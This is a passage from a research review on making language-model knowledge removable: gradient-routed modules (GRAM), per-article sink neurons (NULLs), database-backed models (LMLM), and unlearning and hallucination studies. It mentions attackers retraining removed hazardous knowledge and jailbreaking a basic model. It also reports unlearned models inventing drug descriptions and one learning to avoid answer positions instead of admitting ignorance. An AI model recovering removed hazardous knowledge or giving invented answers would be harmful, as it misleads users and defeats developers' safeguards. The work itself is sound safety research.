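SGTM reserves one part of the network for one subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, using gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Most of the team work at the technology company AE Studio, and they collaborated with Anthropic.

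They keep the ordinary feed-forward block in each layer as the core, and add a small group of neurons next to it for each sensitive domain. If E₀ is the core, E₁ to E₄ are the four modules and h_in is the input to the layer, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_0(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_{i=1}^{4}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches with two positions each give 2⁴, or 16, configurations. A developer who used filtering would have to pretrain 16 models to get them all.

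On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module predict together. The module learns from every such batch, but in the team's main experiment the core learned from only half of them. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler description, in which the general weights are frozen on such text. On general text, the core usually predicts alone, but in a fifth of the batches one randomly chosen module is switched on and also learns. This keeps the core's general performance steady whichever modules are on.

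A company could then run the same model for everyone and switch on the virology module only for users it has vetted, such as the hospital microbiologist. A security analyst could get the cybersecurity module instead. If someone persuaded the basic version to answer a virology question it would normally refuse, it would still lack most of the specialised knowledge.

### GRAM compared with other methods

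Roland and colleagues measured performance by the compute ratio, the fraction of its training that a standard model needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the standard model did 60% of the way through training.

The researchers' first test used children's stories sorted into 48 topics, four of which had modules. They compared GRAM with filtering, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and an unlearning method called MaxEnt, which makes a finished model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. For LoRA, they trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for each removed topic.

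| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on removed topics, probably because most words in a story about aliens also appear in other stories. The models' writing shows the difference more clearly. Given an opening in which Samuel hears a strange whirring outside before dawn, GRAM introduced a small alien when the module was on and tiny robots when it was off.

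The ratios depend a good deal on how much the core is allowed to learn from the removable topics. When the core never learned from them, the ratio was 0.88 for topics with their module on and 0.69 for removed topics. When it always did, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89. SGTM had the same trade-off between learning a subject well and being able to remove it.

The second test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens from each of four domains. The domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM and LoRA both nearly matched five separately filtered models while using a fifth of the training computation. Retraining mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt. The four GRAM modules together made the model about a quarter larger.

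LoRA did as well as GRAM here and is simpler, so a developer might reasonably prefer it. A developer could also presumably add a LoRA adapter for a new domain without repeating the pretraining. Roland and colleagues found two situations in which GRAM did better, one of which was using all the modules together. With all four GRAM modules on, the model did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four active. Switching on all the LoRA adapters together lowered performance in every domain.

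The other difference appeared when the team removed half of the labels when training models with 400 million parameters. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as general text. For GRAM, they trained on it with every module active. On the sensitive domains, GRAM's compute ratio after deletion was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for each of the other two methods. On general text it was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the others. This is strong evidence that absorption works with several modules at once, but the team removed labels without regard to content. A real classifier is more likely to miss a particular kind of document, such as forum posts about viruses, and a module that had learned only from papers might absorb those less well. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

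### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training text for larger models. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. On removed domains, all three fell further behind the standard model as size increased. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on virology mostly by getting better at language in general, which filtering does not prevent. They suggest that large models learn more subject-specific knowledge.

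These results are relative to an unfiltered version of each model. In absolute terms, larger models still predicted the removed subjects better than smaller ones did, so a developer concerned with what a model can do cannot assume that the risk falls as models grow.

Removed knowledge also seemed harder to restore in larger models, but the test used the same half a million tokens of retraining text at every size. By the paper's figures, that was more than a fifth of the virology text the smallest model had trained on, but only about 0.2% of the virology text for the largest. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the trend. The longest retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as much text, so it is unclear how well GRAM would resist a determined attacker. The researchers also did only one training run per method at each of the two largest sizes.

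### Six million removable articles

GRAM suits a few broad subjects that the developer can name in advance, but privacy and copyright requests usually concern one document out of millions. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) presents NULLs, a method developed for such requests at about the same time as GRAM.

One model with one billion parameters was trained on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. A random-number generator seeded with the article's title picks 100 sinks per layer for each article. Two articles therefore share an average of only 1.25 sinks per layer (100 × 100/8,000). To make the model forget an article, the developer turns off that article's sinks.

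NULLs lets every article update the shared neurons. A fact from a single article still ends up mostly in that article's sinks, because updates from other articles keep disturbing the shared neurons, while the sinks are rarely active. The sinks learn the fact first, which leaves little error for the shared neurons to correct, and whatever they had learned of it fades. A fact repeated in many articles stays in the shared neurons because those articles keep reinforcing it there.

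If someone withdrew the document about Ada Morvan, the invented painter, the model would lose her telephone number but keep her birthplace, as the retraining standard requires. In tests on real articles, switching off the sinks gave results close to those of a model retrained without the article. NPO and gradient ascent damaged related facts about as fast as they removed the targeted ones.

Ghosal and colleagues also returned to the Harry Potter books, this time comparing their model with one trained without the books. They grouped web text into 5,000 clusters by topic and gave the seven books a cluster of their own. With the books' sinks off, the model had the same loss on the books as the comparison model and relearned them about as fast as the comparison model learned them. Further training undid NPO's unlearning within ten steps.

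Switching sinks off leaves the information in the weights, which is no protection in an open-weight model. The developer can delete the sinks permanently, but other articles use them too. Each deletion removes one eightieth of the pool, so the share left after k deletions is about

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{80}\right)^{k}$$

After 55 deletions, half the pool would be gone, and other articles would have lost about half of their sinks. A company that received thousands of requests would have to rely on switching. It would also need a way to choose the right sinks for a user's question, since the researchers supplied the correct article when they tested what the model knew.

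The method works poorly for hazardous techniques described in many papers, because the shared neurons would learn them. To prevent this, the developer would have to define all the relevant papers as one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues have no solution yet for requests that do not match a source.

### From experiments to released models

Developers would like to add removable modules to models they have already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* tries this by moving hazardous knowledge into selected experts, the interchangeable blocks of neurons that some large models use. Deleting those experts leaves some of the knowledge in the other experts and in the attention layers, so the method then applies RMU. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses routing on adapters for already trained models of up to 32 billion parameters,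 but it targets behaviours learned in later training, such as reinforcement learning, rather than knowledge from pretraining.

The evidence for SGTM and GRAM comes almost entirely from measuring the models' loss on text. Neither study tested whether the models gave less useful help with a dangerous task. It is also uncertain whether the separation would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. GRAM has not been used in any Claude model, and Anthropic writes that "we're not sure it ever will be".

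Some knowledge may also be too entangled to separate. Designing a vaccine and making a virus more dangerous both require understanding how the virus infects cells. A virology module would contain the knowledge for both, so the company would still have to decide whom to trust with it. If the core keeps enough general biology to be useful, a capable model might work out some of what the module held, or read it in the prompt. When Roland and colleagues presented GRAM on the forum LessWrong, one reply to this objection was that removal would at least force the model to use computation to read or rederive a large body of virology.

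For an open-weight release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules from the public copy and could keep them for vetted customers. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentions the company's modular training research with AE Studio as one of several methods that "may be promising" for making such models safer. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. That testing would determine whether a safeguard works. For GRAM, the tests would have to include much longer retraining than the published experiments did, because deleting a module protects a model about as well as filtering the training data does, and filtering can be easy to undo.

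## Facts kept in a database instead of the weights

GRAM and NULLs still store facts in weights, where nobody can read them. A developer could instead train a model to leave specific facts out of its weights and fetch them from a database, where people can read, change or delete each one. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built models of this kind at Cornell University and described them in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. The team now calls the design a limited memory language model (LMLM).

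An ordinary chatbot with a search tool also looks up facts outside its weights, but the weights still contain whatever it memorised in pretraining. LMLM changes pretraining so that it does little to make the model memorise facts.

### One sentence about Napoleon

Zhao and colleagues use the example "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio, Corsica to Letizia Bonaparte". It helps with countless other sentences to know that people have mothers and are born at some place and time, so that knowledge stays in the weights. The date, the town and the mother's name help with very little else, so they go into the database:

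| Entity | Relation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon | date of birth | August 15th, 1769 |
| Napoleon | place of birth | Ajaccio, Corsica |
| Napoleon | mother | Letizia Bonaparte |

Before training, other language models annotate the text by inserting a lookup before each fact that will be kept in the database. GPT-4o annotated 1,000 documents, and a smaller model helped remove lookups that were badly formatted, too specific or unsupported by the text. A second small model learned from the cleaned examples and annotated the remaining documents. Annotating about three billion tokens of Wikipedia produced a database of 54.6 million rows.

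The start of the sentence now reads roughly "Napoleon was born on [look up Napoleon, date of birth: August 15th, 1769] August 15th, 1769". The training loss leaves out the value that the database returned, just as Rathi and Radford's loss masking left out medical tokens. The model learns to write the query but is not trained to predict the returned value. When the sentence then states the date, the model can copy it, so there is almost nothing to store in the weights.

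When someone later asks about Napoleon's birth, the model writes a database query. A program finds the row closest in meaning to the query, so "birth date" can match "date of birth". It rejects any match with a similarity score below 0.6. Otherwise, it inserts the row's value into the text, and the model continues writing.

### Deleting and correcting a row

When Ada Morvan, the invented painter, moves to the Arnaud Academy, the developer changes one value in the row for her employer. Unlike an edit to the weights, this cannot affect how the model handles other subjects. But the ripple effects remain, because any separate rows for the country she works in and the Lipa School's staff stay wrong until someone changes them too. The developer can at least search the database for every row that mentions Morvan or the school.

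To remove Morvan's telephone number, the developer deletes its row. This works only if the annotation marked every mention of the number, because the model trains normally on any unmarked mention. The loose matching could also return the wrong number. With the row gone, the closest remaining match might be her gallery's telephone number. If that scores 0.7, the program will return it, and the model will give the gallery's number as hers.

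Xu and colleagues point out that deleted information can survive in search indexes, caches and the stored memories of AI agents, so a developer would have to clear those as well. Even so, a regulator could check a missing row far more easily than a change to billions of weights. (Regulators' decisions about current models have not all stood: Xu and colleagues report that a court later set aside Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI.)

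Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to look up facts about the authors in a database, then deleted the rows for ten authors, 5% of the data. The model passed the forget-quality test with no loss of utility, while the unlearning method NPO lost some. During training, the model's loss on the looked-up values stayed high, whereas ordinary fine-tuning quickly reduced it, so the answers had probably never entered the weights. This method can delete only facts taught with lookups, and whatever Llama had memorised in pretraining was still there.

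Keeping facts in a database offers less protection against hazardous knowledge in an open-weight model, because users can attach another database or paste the text into the prompt.

### How much the database adds

Zhao and colleagues also pretrained LMLMs from scratch and compared them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. The tests included FactScore, which measures the share of individual claims in a biography written by the model that a trusted source supports, and T-REx, in which the model completes a short statement, such as one giving a person's profession.

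| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| LMLM, 382 million | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| The same LMLM with the database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% |

With the database, the small model did nearly as well on the factual tests as a model 18 times its size. The comparison favours LMLM somewhat, since its training text and database both came from Wikipedia and the tests cover Wikipedia-style facts. LMLM's general language understanding was about the same as that of the ordinary models.

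The last column also shows that LMLM still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements with the database off. Some of those completions must be guesses, since a model can often infer a plausible profession from the rest of the sentence, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

Ordinary retrieval sometimes does better than LMLM. With models of about 355 million parameters, LMLM scored lower on T-REx than a standard model that had four relevant Wikipedia articles in its prompt (58.7% against 75.8%), though it scored higher on FactScore (23.9% against 20.1%). A full article contains information that the database rows leave out.

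### Queries without words

Many facts do not fit into an entity, a relation and a value. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops that format and stores short passages of text, each linked to its source document. The model produces a marker that means "a fact goes here" instead of writing a query, and the program searches for a match using the model's internal activations at that point. In training, the model learns to produce similar activations for the place where a fact is missing and for a question that the fact answers.

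Co-LMLM, a model of 360 million parameters pretrained largely on general web pages, used a database of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia to score 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of deliberately hard factual questions. It scored 0.5% with the database off, and an ordinary model trained on the same text scored 1.3%. Feldman and colleagues note that 21.7% is about level with GPT-4o-mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model from 2025. But the benchmark is meant to measure what a model remembers, and Co-LMLM could look facts up while those models answered from memory. A larger database of about 2.2 billion entries, which also covers general web pages, made Co-LMLM better at predicting web text.

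### Memories made of weights

Other designs separate facts from the rest of the network but keep them as parameters. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) paired a small "anchor" model, which is always active, with a large bank of memory parameters. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into nested clusters, with 16 at the top level and 65,536 at the bottom. When a question comes in, the program fetches the memory blocks for the matching clusters and adds them to the anchor's feed-forward layers.

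The benefit is largest for rare facts. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct atomic number for 17% of the elements that web text mentions least. Adding a tenth as many memory parameters raised this to 83%. In a smaller model, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the memory bank reduced accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%. A developer could block parts of the bank to withhold a topic, but could not correct a single atomic number by hand, because the memory consists of weights, not text.

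DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has tried separate memory in much larger models. Its design, Engram, fetches stored numbers at certain layers for short runs of two or three tokens. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) tests Engram at 27 and 40 billion parameters, and the 27-billion version beat a comparable model on long texts after training with the same amount of computation. According to *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026), the rest of the network then doesn't have to use computation for simple matching. Engram is meant to improve efficiency, and it would probably be a clumsy tool for removing a fact because its entries belong to short phrases rather than to facts.

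### A small core that reasons

If facts can be stored elsewhere, the model could be much smaller. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised the name "cognitive core" for a model of a few billion parameters that has as little encyclopaedic knowledge as possible in exchange for more ability. A few weeks earlier, a forum post, *A Technique of Pure Reason*, had proposed a similar "pure-reasoner", with tools to supply the missing knowledge.

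One argument for keeping facts in a database is cost. Sean Goedecke imagines a model that runs all day on a phone, sorting messages and researching topics, and reads a short search summary whenever it needs background. Andrej Karpathy also thinks that memory can hinder a model. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, that coding models kept misreading his unusual program because they had "too much memory" of how people on the internet typically write code.

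The main objection, which Goedecke also raises, is that reasoning may need a lot of background knowledge. For example, a model must have learned that some medicines interact before it will look up whether two particular ones do. LMLM avoids the extreme version of this problem by keeping general knowledge in the weights, but nobody has a precise rule for what counts as general knowledge.

Pouransari and colleagues provide some evidence that the two can be partly separated. They tested models on tasks that need specific facts and on tasks that need mostly common knowledge, such as reading comprehension. The "generic" block in the table is a memory of the same size that does not depend on the question.

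| Model with 410 million parameters | Common knowledge | Specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same amount of training | 53.2% | 41.1% |
| Anchor with generic block | 55.5% | 41.8% |
| Anchor with fetched memory | 56.1% | 45.9% |

Without the fetched memory, the anchor model scored 4.1 points lower on specific knowledge but only 0.6 points lower on common knowledge. It still did as well on specific facts as the ordinary model, so it was not really a core that remembers little. None of these tasks requires long chains of reasoning. Pouransari and colleagues leave improving the anchor's reasoning to future work, and the LMLM experiments used models too small to settle the reasoning question.

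### Why models invent facts

Karpathy's core would often lack the fact a user wants, and whether that matters depends on how it responds. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace such errors first to pretraining. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further statements from the same source will then concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. There is no pattern from which to infer a birthday. Yet pretraining rewards the model for producing text like its training data, in which people state dates, so it states one too, and 364 of the 365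 possible dates are wrong. If s is the share of statements that appear once, then, leaving out terms that are small for large datasets,

$$\text{error rate}\;\gtrsim\;s-\delta$$

where δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning how far they are out of line with the training data. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. The result assumes that the training data contain no errors, and real data would make things worse.

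A single mention of a fact is enough to add it to a database, but the database can't supply a birthday that nobody wrote down.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance earns none, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

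$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so it pays to answer only when more than 90% sure.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" rejects the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered only from a fixed list of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Pretraining alone doesn't produce such a program because it would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text.

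### Does knowing less mean inventing less?

LMLM can look up answers in a database, but it doesn't tend to abstain when it has none. Even with the database on, about two thirds of the claims in its biographies lacked support. With the database off, it kept writing biographies, and the share of supported claims fell to 12.8%, slightly below the ordinary model's 14.0%.

Even with its database off, the 360-million-parameter version of Co-LMLM trained only on Wikipedia scored 18.7% on FactScore, compared with 10.0% for its ordinary counterpart, although it did worse on T-REx. More than four fifths of its claims were still unsupported. It may have scored higher on FactScore because, unable to mark a place for a specific fact, it wrote vaguer sentences that were more often true.

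There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) treats a model as a device that uses limited memory to tell facts from other plausible statements. When few plausible statements are true, such a device tends to accept many false ones as true. Moving facts into a database should reduce the pressure on memory, but simply making the model smaller would probably increase it.

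Passing TOFU says nothing about honesty either, because the retain model that sets its standard also answers with fluent inventions.

The NULLs model does something similar when it continues a story. Ghosal and colleagues gave it the opening words of the first Harry Potter book. It continued with Hogwarts and Dudley when the books' neurons were on, but wrote about a city council approving an offer when they were off. Filling a gap this way is harmless in fiction, but the medically filtered model did the same when it attributed botulism to bullying.

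### What unlearned models say

In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how models answer questions after post-hoc unlearning, mostly of hazardous biology. In one example, they asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because it raised the risk of heart problems. A model unlearned with RMU invented a description of the drug, and one unlearned with NPO repeated meaningless tokens. A patient could tell that the repeated tokens were a fault but might believe the invented description.

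Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions. Models trained with gradient ascent or related methods chose it often, but they chose the fifth option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". The NPO model had learned to avoid the first four positions rather than to admit ignorance. When the researchers shuffled the options, it picked "I don't know" 19% of the time and the remark about the weather 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance.

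Training a model directly to say "I don't know" can leave the knowledge in place. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained this way with IDK-AP often declined to answer questions about a subject but still did well on multiple-choice questions about it.

### Teaching a model to admit ignorance

Gu and colleagues' method, ReVa, starts from a model already unlearned with RMU. They collect 20 questions that this model declines to answer and extract the direction its activations take when it declines. ReVa then trains the model to produce that direction on forget-set text. Its loss is the forgetting term of RMU's loss, with the random direction replaced by one that has a learned effect on the later layers. The team asks each question again to test whether the refusal lasts.

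| Training | Declined once | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR (another unlearning method), then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

The original model could answer many of the questions, so it had less need to decline. RMU removed answers without making the model any more likely to decline. ReVa fixed much of this in about six minutes of training on two graphics processors, compared with three and a half hours for IDK-AP. But the RMU model with ReVa chose "I don't know" on only 7% of multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues did not test whether further training would undo ReVa's effect.

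ReVa also seems to base refusals on a question's subject, not on whether the model can answer it. A model using ReVa would probably decline a hazardous biology question that it could still answer, and ReVa doesn't help with obscure people left out of the forget set. For questions about them, the model needs a more general tendency to abstain. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes recent training methods that penalise false statements or reward truthful ones, which would apply to every subject. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it hallucinate more about old ones, which is a reason to add new facts to a database instead.

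Unlearning can target false statements. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) used gradient ascent to make models forget wrong answers, which reduced hallucination on those questions and on similar ones. This only trains the model to avoid certain answers. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* compares a model's output with trusted evidence and traces unsupported passages to a small part of the network, which it edits, but the paper notes that missing knowledge may call for correction instead. Neither approach suits the claim about Arve Hjalmar Holmen very well, because the model had probably never memorised it.

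One advantage of a database is that a failed lookup is a clear sign that the model lacks the fact. A developer could have the program return "no record" and train the model to say so, but this works only if the model does the lookup. Feldman and colleagues found that forcing Co-LMLM to do a lookup before answering raised its scores by up to 9.3 points, so it often failed to search when it should have. Most of its errors on questions about little-known people and things came from retrieving the wrong entry, which gives the model no sign that anything is missing. A search for Holmen's criminal convictions should find nothing, but if it matched the record of someone with a similar name, the model could again call him a murderer and cite that record as its source.
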